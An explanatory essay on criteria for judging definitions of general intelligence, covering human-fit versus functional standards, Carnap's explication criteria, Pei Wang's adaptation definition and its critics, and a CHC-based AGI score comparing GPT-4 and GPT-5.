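# How to judge a definition of general intelligence: by its fit with human cognition or by its functional role

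## What are people disagreeing about when they define general intelligence?

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many different kinds of mental task, including kinds the thinker has not specifically prepared for. Psychologists began trying to measure it in schoolchildren at the start of the twentieth century. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), for machines with the same breadth, is much more recent. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001.

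Neither field has agreed on a definition of general intelligence. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra. Musser collected researchers' reactions in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole Internet first. The two could look at the same test results and still disagree, because much of their dispute is about what "general intelligence" should mean. Very roughly, one camp wants a definition that matches human cognition, and the other wants one based on what intelligence does, whether in humans or in anything else.

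### Generality and level

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do almost nothing else. It has a superhuman level (how well a system does each kind of task) but almost no generality (how many kinds of task the system can do). Musser contrasts it with the first language models, which were barely articulate but general.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, turned the distinction into a grid with performance on one axis and breadth on the other. A version reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI", but calculator software as "Narrow Non-AI". So on this grid, a machine can beat every human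 at a task without counting as even narrowly intelligent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the original grid makes generality all-or-nothing. They grade it in five steps, the highest of which is the entire suite of human cognitive tasks, so breadth as well as performance is measured by comparison with humans.

Nothing with limited resources succeeds at everything, so *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) ties generality to difficulty instead of universal success. Suppose an exam covers ten subjects, each with ten problems graded in difficulty from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). Ann solves the four easiest problems in every subject. Bob solves all ten in four subjects and none in the other six. Both score 40 out of 100, and both have a capability of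 4, the difficulty they reach on average. But Ann is more general, because she solves every problem up to difficulty 4 and none above it, while Bob solves 40 percent of the problems at every difficulty.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, raises a deeper doubt about level than how to score it, arguing that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts at all. An IQ score ranks a person against other people. The scale has no zero, and someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. This seems right, and it is a reason to avoid speaking loosely of "more intelligence" overall. It is a weaker objection to comparing levels on a single task, where a ranking is enough to say that the calculator beats the accountant.

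### From school marks to seventy definitions

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, went looking for general intelligence without first deciding what it was. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, tested how finely 24 village schoolchildren could tell apart tones, lights and weights. He also collected three rankings of their intelligence, one for cleverness in school and two for common sense outside it. All nine correlations between the senses and the rankings were positive, with an average of 0.38 (a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). Rough measurement drags a correlation down, so he corrected for it:

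$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{aa}\, r_{bb}}}$$

Here $r_{aa}$ and $r_{bb}$ are the average correlations among the different gradings of the same ability. They were 0.55 for the intelligence rankings and 0.25 for the sensory tests, which gives 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so the figure is a sign of rough data. Spearman made further checks, whose results averaged almost exactly 1, and found the same pattern at a preparatory school among musical talent, an ear for pitch, and marks in classics, French, English and mathematics. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share one fundamental function "(or group of functions)", and left others to find out what it was. Psychologists now call it the general factor, or *g*.

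Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, describes Godfrey Thomson's rival to the common-factor explanation of correlated test scores. Thomson held that each test draws on a great many small things: genes, scraps of information, and habits of thought. That would produce exactly the same correlations as a few common factors, so the correlations are real but cannot by themselves show what causes them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that, surprisingly, AI researchers later debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to this literature, which already had a definition of it.

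By the 1920s intelligence tests had spread well beyond schools, and American newspaper readers were alarmed to learn that army testers had put the nation's average "mental age" at about fourteen. Boring tried to calm them in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), writing that measurable intelligence is simply what the tests test. He meant this as a modest proposal, though people often quote it as a joke or a surrender. He called the definition narrow, admitted that the ordinary word means much more, wished psychologists had picked a technical term, and offered his version only until further observation allowed them to extend it. Under this definition, a mental age of fourteen is a fact about test scores, and a competent army surgeon could score low.

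In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think. He refused to answer by studying how people use the word "think", since an opinion poll could then decide the matter. Instead, he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

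One of Turing's sample exchanges shows that a machine can do better in the game by imitating human limitations. Someone asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the machine replies with 105621. The correct answer is 105721. A person might take that long and make that mistake, while an instant correct answer would give the machine away. Turing considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called it very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway. On that reading, passing is evidence that a machine thinks, but failing doesn't prove that it can't.

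*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions, eighteen from dictionaries and other collective sources, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. Lewis Terman defines intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, Howard Gardner as the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values, and Marvin Minsky as "the ability to solve hard problems". Legg and Hutter thought many of the definitions had the same meaning in different words, and used them to write their own in terms of goals and environments. They also granted that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one.

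### What a definition is for

Given that concession, a critic has to know what a definition was meant to do, though some of the seventy may still be better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several purposes that are easy to confuse.

A descriptive definition states what people already mean by a word. If speakers clearly apply "intelligent" to something the definition leaves out, the definition fails. A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning that need not match earlier use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stipulates that, within the report, "AGI" means a system of roughly median human-level intelligence, so the fact that other people use the term differently doesn't make the definition wrong.

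Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it, falls between these. It replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for use in inquiry, keeping some central uses of the old word and stipulating the rest. The encyclopedia's example is the ordered pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩, which set theory defines as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. Nobody meant that by "pair" before, but the definition gives mathematicians the one property they need, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match. It also has the odd consequence that *x* is a member of a member of the pair, but mathematicians don't mind this.

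A working definition is adopted for a purpose and judged by how well it serves that purpose rather than by whether it is true. Boring's definition of intelligence was a working definition. An explication is a working definition that also preserves some of the word's past usage, and Carnap gave criteria for judging which explications are better. If definitions of general intelligence are working definitions, neither camp can settle the dispute by asserting that its version is what intelligence really is. Each has to say which uses of the word it means to keep and what it wants the definition for.

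### Three things "human fit" can mean

The human-fit standard is the view that a definition of general intelligence is good to the extent that it matches human cognition. The functional standard is the view that a definition is good to the extent that it captures what intelligence does, regardless of what kind of system does it. Early uses of "AGI" already leaned toward different standards. Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's definition, which compares machines with the human brain and with the work that human intelligence would otherwise do. They also quote a definition from the book for which Legg supplied the term, which requires some self-understanding and self-control but emphasizes solving varied problems in varied contexts and learning to solve new ones.

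Much of the apparent conflict between the standards comes from the ambiguity of the word "match". Humans can be the agreed example of general intelligence, the standard for measuring its level, or the model for how any general mind must be organised internally. A person can accept one of these roles without accepting the others.

One way to define general intelligence is to point to humans, who can learn chess, tax law and sailing without an inborn instinct for any of them. Philosophers call this an "ostensive" definition. It gives inquiry a starting point but leaves open which features of the example matter, so a functionalist has no reason to reject it. Some people reject it on other grounds. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. This seems too strong as an objection to using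 humans as an example, because an example of generality only has to be more general than the available alternatives, and humans are certainly more general than the chess engine Stockfish.

Using humans as the yardstick raises different worries. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues propose fixing one with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of that sample a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. The choice of sample is arbitrary, and Ben Goertzel, another of the field's founders, told Musser that the human level itself "is an arbitrary point". But an arbitrary choice can still make a vague unit precise, as when a foot is defined as the length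 of a certain rod, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A functionalist can therefore accept a human yardstick as long as nobody confuses it with intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, still prefer an absolute measure, because IQ-style scores rank an individual against a population, and a population of machines would keep changing.

The two standards differ most over whether general intelligence requires a human mental organisation. Someone who thinks it does will deny general intelligence to a machine that does everything a person can, if the machine lacks the human arrangement of faculties or gets its results in a way foreign to human thought. A functionalist has to reject this requirement as part of the definition, but she may accept a similar one as an empirical finding. For example, it might turn out that nothing can do what intelligence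 does without a memory and some way of directing attention, though further evidence could overturn that finding.

The ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues fall close to the line between defining general intelligence by human cognition and defining it by function. The list comes from research on human minds and includes attention, metacognition and social cognition. But they measure what a system accomplishes, not how, and they think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines. They also have a functional reason for including all ten faculties, which is that a system with a serious weakness in one would probably fail at some real-world task that most people manage.

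### Function, behaviour and mechanism

What intelligence does, meaning its function, is different from how a system behaves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) uses the mousetrap to illustrate how a function can define a thing. A trap in a house without mice is still a mousetrap even though it has never caught anything, while a brick that once fell off a shelf onto a mouse is not. Behaviour is what happened on the occasions someone observed. Function covers what the thing would do across a range of circumstances, most of which may never come up. Mechanism is how the thing performs its function, such as with a spring or glue.

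In the philosophy of mind, logical behaviourists claimed that statements about the mind are really statements about dispositions to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) gives a typical counterexample: Gene believes that it will rain but leaves the umbrella at home, because Gene enjoys singing in the rain. The behaviour a belief leads to depends on the person's other mental states. Functionalists therefore define a mental state by its whole causal role, which includes its links to sensory input, behaviour and other inner states, and they accept that neurons or silicon could fill that role. Functionalism is a theory about mental states such as beliefs and pains. The functional standard for intelligence is more limited, so a person can accept it and still doubt that silicon could feel pain.

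Ned Block's imaginary machine, usually called Blockhead, is a test case for the difference between judging intelligence by its likeness to human cognition and judging it by its function. The machine stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length and answers by looking them up, so its behaviour in a typed test of that length is faultless. Most people feel that it has no intelligence at all, and a functionalist can explain why without mentioning brains, because the machine can't do any task outside its table. In a harder version, the machine has a table for every task and every situation. A consistent functionalist then has to call it intelligent, which some readers will see as a good reason to reject functionalism.

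For machines that could actually be built, examining how they work still helps us judge what they can do. In the experiments in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, participants got only one example of each agent's behaviour, so they had to use its algorithm as evidence of how well it would do elsewhere. Morris and colleagues' principle that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities rather than mechanisms still allows us to examine a system's mechanism when test scores alone can't show whether it learns or uses a lookup table.

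## What makes one working definition better than another?

Carnap developed explication, the method of replacing a vague concept with an exact one, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Scholars at the time were offering rival definitions of "probability" and calling one another's definitions wrong. Carnap thought that charge was misplaced. Since no exact concept can coincide with a vague one, he argued, a replacement can only be more or less satisfactory than its rivals.

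Without criteria, people could choose whatever working definition they like, so Carnap laid down four: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) quotes Carnap's wording of each criterion and applies them to intelligence.

### Carnap's four criteria

A new concept is similar enough to the old one if people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. Carnap wrote that "close similarity is not required, and considerable differences are permitted", but a new concept can still be too different. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which would be simple and exact but unrelated to what anyone means by the word.

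An exact definition gives rules for using the new concept that are precise enough to connect it with the rest of science. The Cambridge Dictionary defines intelligence partly as the ability to understand and learn well. Chen objects that scientists have no settled definition of "understand" either, and that "learning well" may mean one thing for a person and another for a machine.

Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", which in an empirical science means laws. Temperature, for example, appears in a great many laws. Concepts that put a number on something are usually more fruitful than concepts that only rank things ("warmer") or sort them into classes ("metal"), but not always. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, then dropped it after finding no laws that connected it with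 other quantities. Simplicity matters least, and scientists use it mainly to choose between concepts that are otherwise about equally good.

Carnap uses the word "fish" to illustrate a good trade-off among the criteria. In prescientific usage it covered roughly anything that lives in the sea, including whales, dolphins and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, for cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates that have gills throughout life. The change sacrificed some similarity to the old concept, under which a sailor could correctly call a whale a fish. But the members of *Piscis* have far more anatomy and physiology in common than aquatic animals in general do, so zoologists can state many more laws about them. The old concept wasn't false, but the new one was more useful to zoologists and still applied to cod, herring and most other things that people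 had been calling fish.

Before comparing scholars' definitions of probability, Carnap looked at which everyday concept each was trying to replace. He found two. Probability₁ is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and probability₂ is how often something happens in the long run. A detective who says that the butler is probably guilty means the first, because there is no long run of cases to count. An insurer who works out the probability of a house fire from past claims means the second. We can't fault the detective's estimate for not being a frequency. Carnap also denied that any broader concept could cover both, so two scholars arguing about the "true" definition could be defining different concepts and not actually disagreeing.

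### Similarity to usage is not similarity to human minds

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) applies these criteria to intelligence, taking similarity to mean agreement with common usage. Some of that usage is clear. The word was first used for a human capacity, so a definition that didn't apply to an ordinary person would be defining something else. People also talk sensibly about the intelligence of animals, groups and possible extraterrestrials, so a definition that ruled these out in advance would fail too. And most people don't call a program that sorts a list intelligent, even though sorting is useful and a person would do it by thinking.

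These facts all concern which things people call intelligent, and none of them requires an intelligent thing to have a mind arranged like a human one. Wang compares this to flight. An engineer could reasonably aim either "to fly" or "to fly as a bird", but anyone who confuses the two goals will reject good aircraft for not being enough like birds. Because a definition built on the structure of the human brain excludes the intelligent extraterrestrials that ordinary speakers can easily imagine, it could do worse on similarity than a definition that never mentions the brain.

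Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describe humans in Wang's approach as "exemplars of the explicandum, not necessarily its sole arbiters". Humans are the clearest cases of what the word applies to. Herring are likewise clear cases of fish, but zoologists didn't have to define fish by their resemblance to herring. So Carnap's first criterion alone is not enough to justify the human-fit standard. A supporter of that standard must also argue that the way human cognition is organised is what makes people clear cases of intelligence.

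Usage doesn't fully determine a definition, because someone has to judge which uses belong to the word's core meaning, and two careful people could judge differently. For example, companies call their products "intelligent" to mean "better", and Wang reasonably leaves that use out because he doesn't count it as part of the core.

Wang shows how much room there is by describing a human *H* and a computer *C* in the same way, as a stream of percepts *P* (what comes in), a series of internal states *S*, and a stream of actions *A* (what goes out). Every definition of AI then demands some likeness between *C* and *H*, and Wang finds five kinds in use:

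- **Structure:** percepts, states and actions all correspond, as in a simulation of the brain.
- **Behaviour:** only percepts and actions correspond, as in Turing's imitation game.
- **Capability:** the computer gives similar solutions to particular problems, whatever it does otherwise.
- **Function:** the computer carries out separate mental operations, such as planning or learning, in a similar way.
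- **Principle:** the rule leading from the system's whole history of percepts to its whole history of actions is similar, though the percepts and actions themselves may be completely different.

All five definitions start from human intelligence, but they lead to different machines. Many researchers assume that the approaches will converge, or that each captures part of the truth. Wang doubts this, because designing a machine to resemble people in one of these ways often works against resembling them in another. "Intelligence" seems to cover several concepts, much as "probability" did before Carnap distinguished two meanings of the word.

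### Wang's definition

Wang's own definition is of the last kind. Intelligence, on this definition, is the capacity of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment while operating ...".

A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. A sorting program has both, while a visitor trying to reach a museum in a strange city ten minutes before it closes has neither and relies on half-remembered directions and the look of the streets. Wang thinks that minds are usually in the visitor's position. An intelligent system has limited processing power, and new tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment and lose value if it answers late.

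Adaptation means using past experience to predict what is coming and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. It has to happen within the lifetime of one system, which excludes the evolution of a species. Wang also counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, even if it fails. If the world changes without warning, a sensible adjustment may make things worse, but it was still adaptive given the system's experience. The opposite of intelligence is therefore a fixed ability, such as instinct in animals or ordinary computation in machines, not an inability to solve problems. In a stable environment, a fixed ability may even work better than an adaptive one.

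According to Chen, a survey of experts found this the most widely accepted of nine definitions, with 56 percent agreeing or strongly agreeing. The survey gives some evidence of how specialists use the word, though popularity isn't one of Carnap's criteria. According to *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, a post by OpenNARS, the project that develops Wang's software, the survey had 567 participants, and some of them rejected the limit on resources. Legg and Hutter also reject it, and hold that people don't normally judge a thing's intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang appeals to usage in reply, noting that intelligence tests have time limits and that few people think it is intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility and picking the best. The second observation seems right and is hard to explain if resources don't matter.

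### What the commentators objected to

In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's paper, several of which amount to complaints that the definition is too short. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, argues that it fails on exactness, because nobody can tell what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means without reading two and a half pages of explanation. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, admires the definition but points out that "adaptation" also describes evolution, and even sand taking the shape of a bucket. He would add to the definition that an intelligent system can adapt under constraints that it or somebody else chooses freely, such as washing the dishes before noon, because evolution can't accept an instruction like that.

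Wang's longer explanation already excludes evolution, so Thórisson's objection applies to the one-sentence version, as does Stone's. If the extra pages make the meaning clear, the full definition is fairly exact but not simple, and simplicity is what Carnap cared about least. Thórisson prefers long working definitions for complicated subjects. He compares a working definition to a searchlight and writes that leaving out an essential feature can move researchers to a different subject without their noticing. In his example, psychologists who defined a child's cognitive development as the difference in ability between two dates would end up comparing test scores when they had meant to study how a mind grows.

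Crosby and Shevlin look for cases that the definition gets wrong. Their "Fragile Genius" is a composer who writes magnificent symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. This example is only a weak objection to the definition. No known procedure produces a magnificent symphony, so the composer is already working with insufficient knowledge when he writes one.

The "Resilient Expert" is harder to dismiss. It has so much knowledge, and so many backup methods, that it rarely runs short of either. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light when the sky is overcast, and by keeping track of their own movement. Wang could call that instinct, but Crosby and Shevlin ask readers to imagine an expert with the same abundance in every field, acquired through great effort. It would be odd to say that its intelligence disappeared on the day its education was complete.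 Wang could reply that his definition requires only the "capacity" to adapt, so an expert that *could* still adapt if it had to would remain intelligent. The definition does exclude an expert that knows everything and can learn nothing, but that is close to the harder version of Blockhead, and people's intuitions about that machine are divided anyway.

Crosby and Shevlin conclude that success at difficult tasks should have some place in the definition. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* partly does this by offering a version in which the system achieves its goals, rather than merely adapting, under the same shortages.

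Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, criticizes Wang for defining "intelligence" without defining "artificial", and for paying little attention to what psychologists have written. Wang's answer to the second charge is that psychologists mostly study differences between people, so they have no reason to mention that everyone they study is short of time and knowledge, but someone comparing people with computers does. Rapaport would rather define AI as "computational cognition", where cognition is a list that includes belief, emotion, memory, language and planning. Wang objects to definitions that rest on such vague terms, and Rapaport replies that research will make them precise in time. That may well happen, but a definition that becomes precise only when the research is finished can't do much to guide it.

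### Six definitions compared

Chen wants a single definition for comparing people with machines, and judges six candidates. Chen gives the verdicts in words, which are roughly condensed below.

| Intelligence as | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Weak | Good | High for people, doubtful for machines | Weak |
| Solving complex problems | Mixed | Weak | Doubtful | Strong |
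| Maximising reward | Weak | Mixed | Weak | Strong |
| Adapting to the environment | Weak | Good | Doubtful | Strong |
| Learning efficiently | Weak | Weak | Satisfactory | Weak |
| Predicting | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Strong |

Chen grants that IQ scores have been useful in psychology, education and law. But defining all intelligence by IQ would mean that infants, animals and people who can't read have none, because they can't take the test. Average scores have also risen by 5 to 25 points per generation, faster than many scholars believe intelligence has risen. A machine trained on material close to the test may score well and do badly elsewhere. And although an IQ score looks simple, it is a weighted combination of subtest results.

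Defining intelligence as complex problem solving requires some way to exclude easy problems, since slime moulds can find the shortest path through a maze. But a problem that is complex for one solver may be easy for another. Very hard problems are difficult to use in tests because the testers may not know the answers themselves. Chen adds a thought experiment in which a person climbs inside a powerful robot and can suddenly solve many more problems without becoming more intelligent. This objection is fairly easy to meet. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) takes up a definition from McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that limits intelligence to "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", which excludes the robot's arms.

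Chen argues that defining intelligence by reward favours greed. A child who takes one marshmallow now has more reward at that moment than a child who waits for two, but adding up reward over time favours the child who waits. Chen replies that the total can't show whether the child foresaw the result or was lucky, which is true of one trial but much less true of fifty. A better objection is that a person and a machine may not have the same goal. If the machine plays a puzzle game for points and the person plays partly for fun, their scores don't measure the same effort. Chen also faults the definition because the human brain handles hunger, sleep and other desires through several chemical systems, which a single reward number doesn't capture. This last argument tests the definition against human brains, but Carnap's criterion only requires a test against how people use the word.

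Chen thinks adaptation is too broad a definition, because bacteria, viruses that infect several species, and tardigrades (microscopic animals that survive freezing) all adapt well. Chen also thinks that the definition neglects planning for the future, and that nobody could test a system in every environment. The objection about breadth applies more to the bare word "adaptation" than to Wang's definition, which requires a system to learn from its own experience. A tardigrade doesn't learn to survive freezing. Wang's definition doesn't neglect the future either, because he counts using experience to predict the future as part of adapting.

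Defining intelligence as learning efficiency fails mainly on similarity. Children learn many things faster than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up. The definition also has a problem with exactness, because it doesn't settle which of two students is more intelligent if one learns quickly and then slows down near the end, while the other starts slowly and overtakes her. Chen also objects that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, but this reading seems uncharitable, since efficient learning is most valuable when data are scarce.

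The point about children may show that "intelligence" covers both what someone can do and how readily she learns to do more. Ordinary speakers call a quick child bright, and they also call an experienced judge intelligent, though the judge might now be slow to learn a new language. If so, problem solving and learning efficiency are replacements for different concepts, like probability₁ and probability₂, and it is not a flaw in either that it fails to capture the other.

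Prediction is the best candidate because testers can check it easily and good performance on a test usually carries over to similar situations outside it. But defining intelligence as prediction ignores whether someone acts on what they foresee. Under this definition, two people who foresee rain equally well are equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella, and a weather-forecasting system counts as intelligent. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

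### How the weights change the winner

Since no candidate wins on every criterion, somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts. Wang describes the final choice as a "weighted sum" whose weights are subjective. If $s_i$ is a definition's score on criterion *i* and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1, then:

$$\text{total} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Suppose we give three definitions invented scores out of 10. A is close to ordinary usage but vague, B is exact and useful but far from what people usually mean, and C is passable on every criterion.

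| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Exactness | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Fruitfulness | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Simplicity | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Total, usage first (weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | **6.8** | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Total, research first (weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) | 5.0 | **7.6** | 6.0 |

People who agree about every score will still choose A if they care most about ordinary usage and B if they care most about research. C can't win outright under any weights, because the average of A and B is at least 6 on each criterion, so at least one of them always has a total of 6 or more.

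Chen rejects any definition with a serious deficiency on even one criterion, rather than using a weighted sum. If a score below 4 counts as a serious deficiency, A fails on exactness and B fails on similarity, which leaves C. So the rule for combining scores can matter as much as the weights. Chen's rule makes sense if the definition has to serve many people with different aims, because a serious deficiency on any criterion will make it useless to some of them. For one research team with one aim, the rule is probably too strict.

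### Fruitful for what?

A definition's purpose gives reasons to weight some criteria more than others, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Fruitfulness depends on purpose more than any other criterion does, and people use the term differently. For Carnap, a fruitful concept was one that helps to formulate general laws. Chen judges fruitfulness by whether testers can apply a definition at reasonable cost and whether the results match real-world performance. Wang judges it by whether a definition gives researchers a clear goal and helps them make design decisions.

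A set of test problems may be enough to measure intelligence if the test takers are alike in the right ways. Wang explains that IQ tests work better on people than on machines because people start with roughly similar innate abilities. Someone who solves more problems has probably also learned better, so the test measures learning indirectly. But a programmer can build a machine that does well on the test but can't learn.

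An engineer needs a definition that helps her decide what to build. Defining intelligence as whatever the tests test doesn't do this, but Wang's definition guides the design of his own reasoning program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). Because the program never has enough time to finish everything, it divides its effort among tasks by priority, forgets some of what it has stored, and may handle the same question differently at different times. Stone doesn't accept Wang's definition as *the* definition of AI, but still calls the pairing of definition and research programme elegant.

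Yet the same definition would work poorly for forecasting. Wang says that a new NARS has almost no skills, only the potential to acquire them, so an economist could infer very little about employment from the existence of a system that is intelligent in his sense. The "employment test" of the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which Wang discusses, is much more useful for that purpose because it measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The choice of definition also affects which forecasts make sense. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, Wang expects machines to become more intelligent than people, since their set keeps growing while the human one stays about the same. If intelligence is a set of principles, a machine that follows them may be far more powerful than a person, but Wang sees no further level of intelligence for it to reach.

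Lawmakers probably need exactness most, because courts and companies have to agree on what a rule covers. A statute based on Wang's definition would leave a judge to decide whether a program had known enough when it refused someone a loan. Wang thinks vagueness about "AI" makes policy harder. He wants regulators to at least distinguish systems whose behaviour is fixed in advance by their designers from systems that acquire their knowledge, including moral knowledge, after they start running. Stone doubts that policymakers need a general definition at all. He argues that because AI is not one thing, they should write rules for the particular technologies used in each sector. A rule about loan software could then name the software and what it does, without using the word "intelligence".

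## What do definitions based on human cognition say, and what supports them?

A definition of general intelligence that matches human cognition requires an account of what human cognition consists of. Psychologists have several. Most current intelligence tests are based on one of them, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

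### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

CHC grew out of Spearman's discovery that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Later psychologists gave people many more tests and found clusters of tests whose scores correlate especially strongly with each other. For example, a person's vocabulary predicts her general knowledge better than it predicts how well she can rotate a shape in her head. Psychologists find these clusters using factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a small number of hidden abilities that would together produce the observed correlations.

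Cattell divided Spearman's general factor in two. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about new problems with little help from prior knowledge, such as finding the rule behind a row of unfamiliar shapes. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up through learning. Ageing provides some independent evidence that the two are distinct. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines early, while crystallised knowledge peaks later and stays fairly stable for longer. A single ability would not easily explain both patterns.

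Horn added more broad abilities to the list, and in 1993 Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results, in which he arranged abilities in three layers. Kevin McGrew later combined the two schemes. His version has the general factor *g* at the top, sixteen broad abilities in the middle, including fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing and smell, and over eighty narrow abilities at the bottom, such as remembering which word went with which picture. Thomson's warning about Spearman's correlations also applies to these clusters of abilities.

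### A well-educated adult in ten parts

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), who include McGrew, turned this theory into a test for machines. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They dropped bodily abilities such as touch and movement from the CHC list, merged some of the others, and split long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving old information. This left ten domains worth 10 percent each, and an AI that scores 100 percent counts as an AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

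| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Proofread a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put three nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
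| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil for one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

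Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately depart from human testing by weighting all ten domains equally. In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight, but they point out that this correlation may not hold in machines. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

On-the-spot reasoning, the definition's version of fluid intelligence, is worth 10 points, for example. Deduction is worth 2 of them, which a system earns by reaching 86 percent, the human level, on a set of logic puzzles. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, is worth another 2. One question describes a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and asks whether a shopper carrying it to the till is likely to know about the mould. Planning and adaptation are worth 1 point each. The adaptation test is a card-sorting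 task in which the rule changes without warning and the player has to notice from the feedback.

The remaining 4 points are for induction. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one piece missing. The system gets the puzzles once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions, and each version is worth up to 2 points. On each version, the system earns nothing for a score below the human average, 1 point for a score between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 2 for a score at the 90th or above. GPT-5 earned 2 points for induction and none for adaptation, but full marks for everything else in the domain.

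In the tests of long-term memory storage, the examiner teaches the system something, such as an invented cipher or the hobbies of several fictional people. After two days' to a week's worth of other experiences, the system has to use what it learned in a new session without looking anything up. Neither model earned any points, and a person who failed all of these tests would have severe amnesia.

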